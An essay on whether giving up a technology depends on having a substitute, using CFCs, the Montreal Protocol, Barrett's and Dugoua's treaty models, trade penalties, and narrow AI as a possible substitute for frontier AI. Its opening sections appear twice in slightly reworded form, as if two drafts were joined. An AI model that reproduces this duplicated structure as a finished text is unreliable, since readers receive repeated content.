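# Substitutes and Restraint: Does Giving Up a Technology Depend on Having a Replacement?

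## What does it mean to say that a substitute made restraint possible?

Technological restraint is a decision not to develop, deploy or keep using a technology that is within reach and has real uses. Governments made such a decision about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in sprays, refrigerators, foams and cleaning fluids that destroy stratospheric ozone. Several nuclear-armed states gave up biological and chemical weapons, and many countries have taken particular pesticides off the market. People who study these cases often explain them by a substitute, meaning another product, method or capability that does the job for which people wanted the technology. In their view, the old technology was easy to give up because its users had something else. If that is right, a proposal to hold back the most capable AI systems looks realistic only if something could take their place.

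The claim comes in stronger and weaker versions. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* makes a strong one, that advances in CFC alternatives had smoothed the way for policy long before governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals. *The Killer Robots Are Here* (Crootof, 2015), a law-review article on autonomous weapons, makes a weaker one. It draws on past bans and failed attempts to identify eight traits that seem to make a ban more likely to succeed, one of which is that states have other means to the same military objective. Dialogue Earth also describes a "virtuous circle" in which technology and policy advance each other.

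### Replacing a function

A technology can have several functions, each with its own substitutes. CFCs are a clear example. They were non-flammable, non-toxic, cheap and versatile, as Brink News notes, so they served both as the propellant in spray cans and as the working fluid in refrigerators.

Whether CFCs had a substitute depended on the use. In a spray can, the gas only has to push the contents out. Butane and similar gases can do that, as can a hand pump, and a deodorant stick needs no spray. The United States could therefore ban CFCs from most aerosols in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol. Replacing CFCs in refrigerators was harder. A refrigerant circulates for years in a sealed circuit, boiling where it absorbs heat and condensing where it releases heat. A replacement has to boil and condense at suitable temperatures and pressures, leave the compressor's seals and lubricant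 intact, and not poison or burn the household if it leaks. Engineers had also designed the machines around CFCs.

The deodorant stick shows that a substitute need not resemble the thing it replaces. This broad definition is useful, but it can make it impossible to refute the claim that a substitute enabled restraint. If going without counts as a substitute, every case of restraint had one, and the claim is trivially true. We can avoid this by specifying the technology's function before looking for substitutes and counting only things that perform it.

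The definition does not require a substitute to be safe. Users of CFCs moved to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to ozone, and then to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete the ozone layer but include powerful greenhouse gases. This is an example of regrettable substitution, in which the replacement for a harmful technology proves harmful in another way.

### On paper, proven, affordable

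Authors who disagree about whether a substitute existed often mean different things by "existed". A substitute is known on paper once someone has identified it in principle. It is proven once someone has shown that it works for the intended use. It is affordable once it is on sale at a price users will pay.

A substitute can be known well before it is ready to use, as the refrigerant HFC-134a shows. Pielke's *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* reports that DuPont, which then had a quarter of the world market in CFCs, identified HFC-134a as a replacement for its own product Freon in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980. The patent shows that DuPont knew how to make the compound, but not that a compressor would run on it for fifteen years or that a refrigerator factory could order it in bulk. Two historians could therefore disagree about whether a replacement existed a decade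 before the Montreal Protocol and both be right, if one means a known compound and the other means a product that manufacturers could use.

Affordability also depends on who is buying. The parties to the ozone treaty discussed replacing HFCs in turn at a workshop in April 2015. According to C2ES, an American climate-policy organisation, the issues included whether alternatives would be available in adequate quantities, from several suppliers and at reasonable prices, and whether a few companies' patents would shut others out. A product can meet these conditions for a large American manufacturer but not for a small one elsewhere.

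Restraint also changes prices. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development*, a book chapter on speeding up safer technologies, reports that the price of a solar module drops by 20% with every doubling of the total volume shipped. After ten doublings, the price is about 11% of where it started. When prices fall this way, a rule that forces people to buy the substitute helps make it affordable. Restraint can keep the old technology from getting cheaper. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, argues in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* that nuclear plants were getting cheaper with experience until around 1970, when regulation and public opposition slowed construction, and so slowed the learning. Someone who compares the two technologies decades after such a decision will therefore see a better substitute and a smaller sacrifice than the people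 who had to decide did.

### Four causal claims

"A substitute made restraint possible" can mean any of four things.

| The substitute was... | What the claim asserts | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Necessary | Nobody gives up a useful technology without a substitute | One clear case of restraint with no substitute |
| Sufficient | Where a substitute exists, restraint follows | One clear case in which people had a substitute and kept the old technology |
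| Helpful | Restraint is likelier, earlier or cheaper with a substitute than without | Equal rates of restraint among similar technologies with and without substitutes |
| A result | Restraint, or the threat of it, leads people to develop the substitute | A substitute on sale before anyone had reason to expect a rule |

The last claim reverses the usual order, with restraint leading to the substitute. Economists call this induced innovation. A rule makes the old technology costly, so research into replacements becomes profitable. Dugoua's *International Environmental Agreements and Directed Technological Change* (2018) sets out two readings of the Montreal Protocol on ozone. Negotiations may succeed only once technical solutions are available, in which case the treaty spreads existing technologies, or the treaty may itself prompt the research. The 2023 journal version, *Induced innovation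 and international environmental agreements*, concludes that the protocol did increase research on alternatives, and contrasts this with game-theoretic models in which states agree only when agreement costs them little.

The claims can be true together if each specifies a stage in the substitute's development. One can consistently hold that a substitute known on paper was necessary for the ozone treaty and that the treaty then made it affordable. Pielke makes a similar point when he writes that technology enabled political action "and vice versa". I suspect much of the disagreement over CFCs is between people talking about different stages.

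The sufficiency claim is also interesting only where the old technology keeps some advantage that its users must give up. If the replacement is better and cheaper in every respect, users switch and nobody has to decide to give up the old technology. In Sandberg's example, petroleum products made whale oil unnecessary, and people who stop buying a product for that reason have not shown restraint.

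### Evidence that could separate them

The first step is to check whether the substitute became affordable before or after the decision to give up the technology. If it became affordable only afterward, an affordable substitute was not necessary for the decision. If it was affordable beforehand, it may have been necessary, or it may have played no part. The date of a rule also can't settle whether regulation prompted the substitute, because firms respond to the threat of regulation. DuPont identified HFC-134a as a substitute for CFCs in 1976, eleven years before the Montreal Protocol, but the prospect of regulation may already have influenced its work, since chemists had warned in 1974 that CFCs could damage the ozone layer.

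Prices at the time of the decision show how much users were giving up. Records of what decision-makers believed matter at least as much. A minister who wrongly expects a replacement within five years will act as if one were coming, and a replacement that decision-makers don't know about cannot influence them. Minutes and internal memos are better evidence of these beliefs than public testimony, because a producer facing a ban has a strong incentive to say the alternatives aren't ready.

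Comparison cases provide the strongest evidence but are the hardest to find. Dugoua compared molecules that could replace CFCs with molecules that have similar uses but no connection with ozone, and found that patents and scientific articles on the CFC substitutes increased relative to the others after the ozone treaty. That is good evidence that restraint produced substitutes. It cannot settle whether governments would have signed if no possible substitutes had been known, because there was only one such treaty.

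A comparison also has to account for low demand, which is easy to mistake for a substitute because in both cases people have little to lose. Sandberg reviewed many attempted bans and concluded that they can work when the infrastructure is large, expensive and visible or the use is obvious, when few people want the technology, and when there is a single point of decision and enforcement. He doesn't include substitutes among these conditions, and he attributes the success of the bans on human reproductive cloning to very low demand. Would-be parents do have other ways to have a child, however, and these could count as substitutes, depending on how the function of cloning is defined. If the function is to have a child, cloning had substitutes, and they could explain the low demand. If it is to have a genetic copy, cloning had no substitute, and low demand is a separate explanation because hardly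 anyone wanted a copy.

### Why the known cases may mislead

Any test of the four claims relies on known cases, which are a skewed sample. The volume *Technologies in Decline* describes an "innovation bias" among scholars, who have studied the rise of technologies much more than their decline. Technologies that nobody built are even harder to study. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas writes that people remember the failures of arms control, while weapons that were never built become obscure footnotes. He adds that when a state drops a technology out of concern about its risks, historians can misread the motive and assume that the technology was never viable.

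Maas has made the broadest attempt to collect such cases. His longlist had about 160 candidates, though he calls it preliminary, with many entries needing further work. His essay's examples from it include Edward Teller's plans for a 10-gigaton bomb, the radiological "death dust" weapons that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned, and the mechanised sawmills that inventors in England left alone for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. He defines restraint as a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing, or at least deploying, a technology. The definition used here is a little broader because it also covers giving up something already in use, as with CFCs.

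In the essay, Maas sorts his examples by reasons such as legal uncertainty, bureaucratic infighting, treaty commitments, cost and fear of the risks. He mentions substitutes only in passing, where he allows that some actors stopped because they thought a technology "would be redundant with other technologies". This is not evidence that substitutes seldom matter, since he was not asking about them. Asking about them could change the explanation of one of his own cases. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to a culture that saw petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring, but an engineer might answer that batteries of the day stored too little energy and that the petrol engine was the better substitute.

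A smaller collection leans the other way, toward cases without good substitutes, because of how its cases are chosen. AI Impacts looks for what it calls resisted technological temptations, cases in which someone passed up substantial value because of harms that would fall on others. A good substitute reduces the value passed up, so technologies with the best substitutes are the least likely to qualify. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* has three investigated cases: geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It attributes them to opposition from scientists, activists and the public, to accidents, and to ethics boards that are blamed for harm but get no credit for benefits. None of these explanations mentions a substitute, although two of the technologies had one. Other power stations also make electricity, and several covid vaccines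 won approval through conventional trials before the first trial that deliberately infected volunteers with covid. CFCs are on the group's list of plausible cases that it has not investigated.

A deeper problem with a list of only restraint cases is that it can't show whether substitutes made restraint more likely. Suppose a researcher finds 45 cases, 30 of which had a substitute. They might come from 100 dangerous technologies with substitutes and 100 without. People then gave up 30% of the first group and 15% of the second, so having a substitute doubled the chance of restraint. But the same 45 cases might come from 160 technologies with substitutes and 80 without, in which case people gave up just under 19% of each group and substitutes made no difference.

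## What does it mean to say that a substitute made restraint possible?

Technological restraint is a decision not to develop, deploy or keep using a technology that is within reach and has real uses. Governments decided to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used for decades in sprays, refrigerators, foams and cleaning fluids. Several nuclear-armed states gave up biological and chemical weapons, and many countries have taken particular pesticides off the market. People who study these cases often explain them by the availability of a substitute, meaning another product, method or capability that does the same job. On this account, the old technology was easy to give up because its users had something else. If restraint needs a substitute and the most capable AI systems have none, proposals to hold those systems back look less realistic.

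The claim that a substitute made restraint possible has stronger and weaker versions. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* makes a strong one, arguing that advances in CFC alternatives had smoothed the way for policy long before governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals. But it also describes a "virtuous circle" in which technology and policy advance each other. *The Killer Robots Are Here* (Crootof 2015), a law-review article on autonomous weapons, makes a weaker claim. It draws on past bans and failed attempts to identify eight traits that seem to make a weapons ban more likely to succeed, one of which is that states have other means to the same military objective.

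### Replacing a function

A technology can serve several functions, each with its own substitutes. CFCs, for example, were non-flammable, non-toxic, cheap and versatile, according to Brink News. The same family of chemicals was therefore used both as the propellant in spray cans and as the working fluid in refrigerators.

Whether CFCs had a substitute depends on the use. In a spray can, the gas only has to push the contents out. Butane and similar gases can do that, as can a hand pump, and a deodorant stick needs no spray. The United States could therefore ban CFCs from most aerosols in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol. Refrigerants are harder to replace. A refrigerant circulates for years in a sealed circuit, absorbing heat as it boils and releasing it as it condenses. A replacement has to boil and condense at suitable temperatures and pressures, leave the compressor's seals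 and lubricant intact, and not poison or burn the household if it leaks. Engineers had also designed the machines around CFCs.

The deodorant stick shows that a substitute doesn't have to resemble the thing it replaces. A broad definition of "substitute" is useful, but the claim that a substitute made restraint possible can then become impossible to refute. If going without counts as a substitute, then every case of restraint had one, and the claim is trivially true. Specifying the technology's function before looking for substitutes, and counting only what performs that function, avoids this problem.

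The definition does not require a substitute to be safe. C2ES, an American climate-policy organisation, describes how users of CFCs moved to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to ozone, and then to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but include powerful greenhouse gases. Replacing one harmful technology with another that proves harmful in a different way, as happened here, is called regrettable substitution.

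### On paper, proven, affordable

Authors who disagree about whether a substitute existed often mean different things by "existed". A substitute is known on paper once someone has identified it in principle. It is proven once someone has shown that it works for the intended use. It is affordable once it is on sale at a price users will pay.

Whether a substitute existed at a given time can depend on what "existed" means. According to Pielke's *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, DuPont, which then had a quarter of the CFC market, identified the refrigerant HFC-134a as a replacement for its own product Freon in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980. The patent shows that DuPont knew how to make HFC-134a, but not that a compressor would run on it for fifteen years or that a refrigerator factory could order it in bulk. A historian who counts an identified chemical as a replacement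 can correctly say that one existed a decade before the Montreal Protocol, and a historian who requires a proven product available in bulk can correctly deny it.

Affordability also depends on who is buying, since a substitute can be available at a reasonable price to a large manufacturer but not to a small one. C2ES reports that when the parties to the ozone treaty turned to replacing HFCs, the issues at an April 2015 workshop included whether alternatives would be available in adequate quantities, from several suppliers and at reasonable prices, and whether a few companies' patents would shut others out.

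Restraint also changes prices. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development*, a book chapter on speeding up safer technologies, cites the pattern that the price per solar module drops by 20% with every doubling of the total volume shipped, so ten doublings would cut it to about 11% of where it started. When prices fall this way, a rule that forces people to buy the substitute helps make it affordable. The reverse can happen to the old technology. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a post from a research group that studies the likely course of AI, gives the example of nuclear plants, which were getting cheaper with experience until regulation and public opposition slowed both construction and learning from around 1970. Anyone who compares the two technologies decades later will therefore see a smaller sacrifice than the people who had to decide did.

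### Four causal claims

"A substitute made restraint possible" can mean any of four things.

| The substitute was... | What the claim amounts to | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Necessary | Nobody gives up a useful technology without a substitute | One clear case of restraint with no substitute |
| Sufficient | Where a substitute exists, restraint follows | One clear case in which people had a substitute and kept the old technology |
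| Helpful | Restraint is likelier, earlier or cheaper with a substitute than without | Equal rates of restraint among similar technologies with and without substitutes |
| A result | Restraint, or the threat of it, leads people to develop the substitute | A substitute on sale before anyone had reason to expect a rule |

On the last claim, the restriction comes first and leads to the substitute. Economists call this induced innovation. A rule makes the old technology more expensive, so research into replacements becomes profitable. Dugoua (2018), in *International Environmental Agreements and Directed Technological Change*, sets out two possible readings of the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty. One is that negotiations succeed only once technical solutions are available, so the treaty merely spreads them. The other is that the treaty prompts the research. In the 2023 journal version, *Induced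 innovation and international environmental agreements*, she concludes that the Protocol did increase research on alternatives, and contrasts this with game-theoretic models in which states agree only when agreement costs them little.

The claims can all be true if each refers to a specific stage of the substitute's development. For example, a substitute known on paper could have been necessary for the ozone treaty, and the treaty could then have made that substitute affordable. Pielke comes close to this when he writes that technology enabled political action "and vice versa". Much of the quarrel over CFCs seems to be between people who have different stages in mind.

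The claim that a substitute is sufficient for restraint is only interesting where the old technology keeps some advantage that its users must give up. If the replacement is cheaper and better in every respect, users switch without anyone having to decide to give up the old technology. Sandberg gives the example of petroleum products making whale oil unnecessary, and a market shift of this kind is not restraint.

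### Evidence that could separate them

The first step is to compare dates. If a substitute became affordable only after the decision to give up a technology, an affordable substitute was not necessary for that decision. If it was affordable beforehand, it may have been necessary, or it may have played no part. Testing whether regulation induced the substitute means looking earlier than the date of the rule, because firms also respond to the threat of regulation. DuPont identified HFC-134a eleven years before the Montreal Protocol, but chemists had published the warning about CFCs and ozone in 1974, so the prospect of regulation may already have influenced the company.

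Prices at the time of the decision show how much users were giving up. Records of what decision-makers believed matter at least as much. A minister who wrongly expects a replacement within five years will act as if one were coming, and a replacement that decision-makers don't know about cannot influence their decision. Minutes and internal memos are better evidence of these beliefs than public testimony, because a producer facing a ban has an incentive to say the alternatives are not ready.

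Comparison cases are the most informative evidence but the hardest to find. Dugoua compared molecules that could replace CFCs with molecules that have similar uses but no connection with ozone, and found that patents and scientific articles on the CFC substitutes increased relative to those on the other molecules after the treaty. This is good evidence that restraint produced substitutes. It cannot show whether governments would have signed without any known candidates, because there was only one ozone treaty.

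Any comparison also has to account for low demand, which is easily mistaken for a substitute because people have little to lose in either case. Sandberg reviewed many attempted bans and concluded that they can work when the infrastructure is large, expensive and visible or the use obvious, when few people want the technology, and when there is a single point of decision and enforcement. Substitutes are not among his conditions. He attributes the success of the bans on human reproductive cloning to very low demand. One could reply that would-be parents have other ways to have a child. Whether that is a rival explanation or a restatement of his depends on how the function of cloning is defined. Cloning had substitutes as a way to have a child, but none as a way to have a genetic copy, which hardly anyone wanted.

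### Why the known cases may mislead

All of this evidence comes from known cases, which are an unrepresentative sample. The volume *Technologies in Decline* describes an "innovation bias" in the study of technology, which has followed the rise of technologies much more than their fall. Technologies that nobody built are even harder to study. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on the legal forum Verfassungsblog, the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas points out that people remember failures of arms control but mostly forget the weapons that were never built. He adds that when a state drops a technology out of concern about its risks, people later assume that it was never viable.

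Maas has also made the broadest attempt to collect such cases. He counted about 160 candidates, but he calls the longlist preliminary and says many entries need further work. The essay's examples include Edward Teller's plans for a 10-gigaton bomb, the radiological "death dust" weapons that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned, and mechanised sawmills, which nobody in England pursued for centuries because people mistakenly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

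Maas sorts the examples in his essay by reasons such as legal uncertainty, bureaucratic infighting, treaty commitments, cost and fear of the risks. He mentions substitutes only in passing, allowing that some actors stopped because they thought a technology "would be redundant with other technologies". He was not asking about substitutes, so their near absence is not evidence that they seldom matter. His account of early electric cars shows how much an explanation can depend on the question asked. He attributes their decline to a culture that saw petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. An engineer might answer that batteries of the day stored too little energy and that the petrol car was simply the better machine.

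AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, a smaller collection, looks for cases in which someone passed up substantial value because of harms that would fall on others. Technologies with good substitutes are the least likely to qualify, because a good substitute reduces the value that anyone passes up. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* has three investigated cases (geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers) and attributes them to opposition from scientists and the public, to accidents, and to the incentives of ethics boards. These explanations do not include substitutes, although other power stations also make electricity, and several covid vaccines won approval through conventional trials before the first trial that deliberately infected volunteers with covid. CFCs are on the group's list of plausible cases that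 it has not investigated.

A list containing only cases of restraint can't show whether substitutes make restraint more likely. Suppose a researcher finds 45 cases, 30 of which had a substitute. If 100 dangerous technologies had substitutes and 100 did not, people gave up 30% of those with substitutes and 15% of those without, so a substitute doubled the chance of restraint. If instead 160 had substitutes and 80 did not, people gave up just under 19% of each group, so substitutes made no difference. The researcher's list would be the same in both cases. It could still refute the claim that a substitute is necessary, since one clear case of restraint without a substitute is enough. But testing whether substitutes are sufficient, or even help, also requires data on the technologies that people kept.

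### Developing substitutes on purpose

Some researchers propose developing substitutes deliberately instead of waiting for them to appear. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) took up the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of influencing the order in which technologies arrive, so that those that reduce a risk come before those that raise it. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), keeps the idea under a new name. They distinguish three kinds of risk-reducing technology. Safety technologies modify the risky technology, as carbon capture does on a power plant. Defensive technologies reduce the danger without modifying the risky technology, and substitute technologies bring similar benefits at less risk. Their model is the deliberate advance of low-emission energy. The approach requires someone to foresee the harm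 and change the timing, and they find that both are sometimes possible.

Sandbrink and colleagues' proposal relies on the claim that substitutes help. But if restraint produces substitutes, a government that waits for a substitute before imposing a rule may wait a long time for both, and credibly threatening a rule early could be faster. The proposal allows for this, since it also includes delaying or halting the risky technology where that is useful.

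The paper lists AI among the fields where the approach may be particularly promising. Sandberg, who co-wrote it, argues in his own chapter that AI is so desirable that the most plausible way to avoid the risk is to develop techniques that make it safe, and he proposes no substitute. The obvious candidate for a substitute is narrow AI, which is built for one task or field, such as predicting protein structures. (Tool AI is kept under human direction by limiting its autonomy, generality or capability. It overlaps with narrow AI but need not be narrow.) Narrow AI would have to replace frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A general-purpose model has many functions, and each needs its own replacement, as the spray can and the refrigerator did.

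## Why would a substitute make restraint easier, and when is it not enough?

A hypothetical example shows what a substitute changes. Two countries each decide whether to use a technology. Each country that uses it gains g and does harm h to both countries, itself included. CFCs cause this kind of shared harm, because they thin the ozone layer over the country that releases them as well as over everyone else. A country that forgoes the technology gets a substitute worth s.

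If both countries use the technology, each gets g − 2h. If both forgo it, each gets s. If only one uses it, the user gets g − h and the other gets s − h, because harm from the user's technology still reaches it. The table sets g = 10 and h = 4 and varies the substitute's value, s. The last row adds a rivalry gain, discussed below.

| Substitute | Both use | Both forgo | Lone user | Abstainer facing a lone user |
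| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s = 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 | −4 |
| s = 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 | −1 |
| s = 7 | 2 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| s = 7, rivalry gain of 5 | 2 | 7 | 11 | −2 |

With no substitute (s = 0), living with the harm is better than going without, so a treaty to give up the technology would leave both countries worse off.

At s = 3, each country gets 3 if both abstain and 2 if both use the technology. But a country that cheats while its partner abstains gets 6 instead of 3, and a country whose partner cheats gets 2 by using the technology and −1 by abstaining. Each country does better by using it whatever the other does, so both use it and get 2. This is a prisoners' dilemma. A promise alone does not solve it, so the treaty must attach a penalty larger than 3 to use.

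When the substitute is worth 7 (s = 7), each country does better by forgoing the technology whether the other forgoes it too (7 against 6) or uses it (3 against 2), so each gives it up unaided. A country accepts the substitute even though the technology is worth 10, because using the technology would also do that country 4 in harm.

Joint restraint is worth having once s exceeds g − 2h, which is 2 here, and it needs no enforcement once s exceeds g − h, which is 6. Between those values, the treaty needs a penalty larger than g − h − s. A better substitute makes restraint easier mainly by reducing the necessary penalty, which falls by the same amount that s rises.

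If the harm in the model rises from 4 to 6, joint restraint beats joint use even without a substitute (0 against −2), so a substitute isn't necessary when the harm is large. A substitute is sufficient only if it is good enough to cross the upper threshold.

### When a rival gains

So far, a lone user has only avoided the loss that comes from abstaining. Many technologies also give the user a gain that is the abstainer's loss, such as victory in a battle or a larger share of a market. This rivalry gain is r, which we set at 5. A lone user now gets g − h + r, and the abstainer gets s − h − r. If both countries use the technology, the rivalry gains cancel.

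The substitute worth 7, which was enough before, is no longer enough. A country that cheats gets 11 instead of 7, and a country whose partner cheats loses 2 if it abstains but gets 2 if it cheats too. Restraint would hold unaided only if the substitute were worth more than 11, which is more than the technology itself is worth to its user. Whenever r is larger than h, the substitute must likewise be worth more than the technology, so no inferior substitute is enough.

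The alternative is to reduce r. If the rivalry gain falls from 5 to below 1, the substitute worth 7 is enough again. This approach requires something that serves the user and something that removes the rival's advantage, and these may be different things. A farmer who gives up a cheap pesticide needs another way to kill insects and some protection from competitors who still spray. Nuclear deterrence may have removed the rival's advantage for states that gave up biological and chemical weapons, if it made a one-sided attack with those weapons unprofitable.

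A treaty could instead leave r alone and penalise use. In this example, the penalty must exceed 4 if each side can always see what the other does, and 16 if cheating is caught one time in four. Secrecy therefore makes it harder for a treaty to offset rivalry gains, and makes a substitute that removes those gains more valuable.

### Why treaties may form where they add little

Between countries, no court can impose the penalty, so a treaty has to enforce itself. The economist Scott Barrett modeled such treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). In both of his models, when many countries share the resource, treaties improve little on what countries would do alone.

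*The economics of international agreements*, a report for the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, works through an example with ten identical countries. Each country decides how much pollution to cut and pays for its own cuts, which benefit all ten. Countries that join the treaty choose the cuts that are best for the members as a group, while each country that stays out chooses what is best for itself. The ten countries' net benefits total 38,000 with no treaty and would total 200,000 if all ten cooperated.

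The treaty stops growing at three members. Each member earns 4,600, while each outsider earns 6,200 because it benefits from the members' cuts and makes few of its own. An outsider that joined as the fourth member would earn only 5,600, so none joins. Total benefits rise to 57,200, about 12% of the way from the total under no cooperation to the total under full cooperation.

Some treaties do include nearly every country. In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), Barrett explains this by whether countries can credibly threaten to punish one that leaves. If the only punishment is for the remaining countries to resume polluting, they also harm themselves. The more of them there are, the more a full return to pollution harms them as a group, and the less credible the threat is. He shows that the number of countries that can sustain full cooperation depends on the costs and benefits of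 cooperating. Suppose cooperating costs a country 149 and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 1. Then 150 countries can sustain full cooperation, and each gains 1. If cooperating costs 4 and gives every country 3, five countries would each gain 11 from full cooperation, but only two will sign.

The same reasoning, applied to the illustration, implies that a mediocre substitute can leave more countries using the technology than no substitute would. Suppose there are ten countries instead of two, g = 10 and h = 4 as before, and a treaty has no penalty except its own collapse. Members will forgo the technology together only if their number times 4, the harm they spare each other, exceeds 10 − s, what each gives up. With no substitute, that takes three members. A treaty of three is stable, because if one left, the other two would go back to using the technology. A treaty of four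 is not, because one could leave and the other three would still forgo it. With a substitute worth 3, two members are enough, so the stable treaty shrinks to two. With a substitute worth 7, all ten forgo the technology without a treaty. I wouldn't rely on this result heavily, since it depends on the members having no other punishment, but it is a reason to doubt that every improvement in a substitute brings restraint closer.

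Barrett thought the Montreal Protocol fitted his theory. In *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, the last chapter of the FAO report, he cites US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the protocol would bring the United States benefits of $3,575 billion at a cost of $21 billion. Making the same cuts alone would still have brought it benefits of $1,373 billion. On those figures, the United States had a strong reason to make the cuts even without a treaty, and the protocol may have added little to what industrial countries would have done anyway.

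The expected benefit of acting alone to give up CFCs was about 65 times the expected cost, so the benefit would still have exceeded the cost if the substitutes had been far more expensive. On this evidence, the size of the harm mattered at least as much as the quality of the substitutes. But the $21 billion cost was a forecast, and it depended partly on how good the substitutes were expected to be.

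Barrett's reading does not easily explain why the 1978 US ban covered most aerosols but not refrigeration or cleaning. If acting alone was worth so much, the United States should have gone further.

### Tightening in steps

In *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, Dugoua accepts Barrett's account of the first treaty but disputes the conclusions Barrett draws from it. Barrett's models hold the cost of cutting pollution fixed. The theory of induced innovation, which goes back to the economist John Hicks in 1932, implies that this cost will fall once a rule makes the old technology expensive. A treaty can start this process as soon as governments sign it, before any national law changes, if firms believe it will be binding.

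The 2021 version of her paper models this. The marginal cost of cutting pollution in one period depends on how much countries cut in the previous period, and a learning rate sets how quickly that cost falls. Cuts that were too expensive to negotiate in the first period can become feasible in the second.

Suppose the technology has two uses, each with g = 10 and h = 4. The easy use has a substitute worth 5, the hard use has none, and the countries can impose a penalty of 2 on a cheat. A treaty on the easy use holds, because it needs a penalty just above 1. A treaty on the hard use would need a penalty above 6, and the countries would not want one anyway, because joint use is better than going without. Now suppose firms that have lost the easy market, and expect the rule to spread, do research that raises the value of the substitute for the hard use from 0 to 5. The countries then prefer to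 give up the hard use too, and a penalty of 2 is enough to enforce that treaty.

The ozone treaty developed in roughly this way. In 1987 diplomats failed to get a full ban, which the industry lobbied against, and settled for a 50% cut by 1998. Amendments agreed in London in 1990 and Copenhagen in 1992 turned this into a complete ban and added more chemicals. Dugoua considers those amendments the real success. Her patent data support the claim that the rules led to innovation. The claim that innovation then led to stricter terms rests more on the order of events, and on a single treaty.

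Her answer is consistent with Barrett's result at each stage. In her model, learning also raises the amount that countries would cut without any agreement, so later treaties again add little *at the time*. A treaty helps by lowering the cost of later cuts. This depends on how fast costs fall as countries make cuts, and they may not fall at all if a replacement needs a scientific discovery. Some of the early cuts in CFCs came from recycling and more careful use, which gave chemists time to work on the harder applications.

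Countries can also invest in substitutes. Dugoua discusses a 2019 paper by Harstad, Lancia and Russo in which the best self-enforcing agreement has countries overinvest in clean technology, because having it reduces their own temptation to cheat. In the illustration, two countries at s = 3 could pay to raise s above 6 and would then need no penalty. The investment is worthwhile if it costs each country less than it gains by moving from joint use to joint restraint, which is about 4 if s ends up just above 6 and about 5 if it ends up just above 7.

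### Trade penalties

A first step induces innovation only if firms find it credible, and the Montreal Protocol gained credibility through trade restrictions. Article 4 of the 1987 treaty, as published by UNEP, required each party to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty taking effect. It also provided for a later ban on imports of products containing those chemicals, and raised the possibility of a ban on products made with them.

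*Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), also by Barrett, distinguishes two effects of these bans. They stop leakage, in which production moves to countries without the rule and continues to do harm there. They also make it expensive to stay out of the treaty. Countries that punish others with a ban don't damage the ozone layer, as they would by going back to CFCs, and their own manufacturers welcome the loss of cheaper competitors.

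The penalty for staying out also grows as countries join. Suppose that in the ten-country illustration, with a substitute worth 3, each member's trade ban leaves an outsider worse off by 1. Before counting the bans, staying out and using the technology is worth 3 more than joining. An outsider facing two members loses only 2 from the bans and stays out, while one facing four members loses 4 and joins. Each new member gives the remaining outsiders more reason to follow, so the hard part is getting the first few countries to join.

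India's accession to the Montreal Protocol looks like a case of this. According to Inside Climate News's *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, India at first resisted the protocol and planned to expand its production and use of CFCs. It signed in 1992, when it was losing potential markets among the countries that had joined and had been promised payments towards the phase-out. Because the two inducements came together, we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

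A credible penalty may never have to be used. Barrett gives the example of the tariffs the United States put on steel imports in 2002. After the World Trade Organization ruled against them, the European Union prepared tariffs on American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a contested state in the coming presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start.

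The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, agreed in 1997, took the step-by-step approach without the penalty. Its designers also planned a modest start followed by tighter limits, and expected a rising price on emissions to encourage energy research. But it had no effective way to keep countries in or make them comply. The United States never ratified it. Canada did, promising to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but in 2005 they were about 30% above that target. Fossil fuels were also much harder to replace than CFCs. Both differences would make restraint harder, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate their effects.

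Trade penalties would be harder to use against greenhouse gases than against CFCs. A customs officer can establish that a refrigerator contains CFCs, but two identical products from the same country can have caused very different emissions, depending on how the factory got its electricity. Barrett also doubts that very painful trade restrictions would be credible or seem legitimate. Still, in a January 2024 article for Project Syndicate, he and his co-authors called for narrower binding climate agreements that follow the Montreal model. If nobody trades a technology, such as a weapon a state makes for itself, an import ban would not hurt the state, and a different penalty would be needed.

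### Where the illustration is too simple

Countries usually have to decide whether to give up a technology before they know how good the substitute will be. Suppose the substitute is equally likely to be worth 7 or 0. Joint restraint then has an expected value of 3.5, compared with 2 for joint use, but each country still has a reason to cheat. Once the countries know the substitute's value, a treaty no longer helps. If the substitute is worth 7, both countries will give up the technology without a treaty, and if it is worth 0, both will want to leave the treaty.

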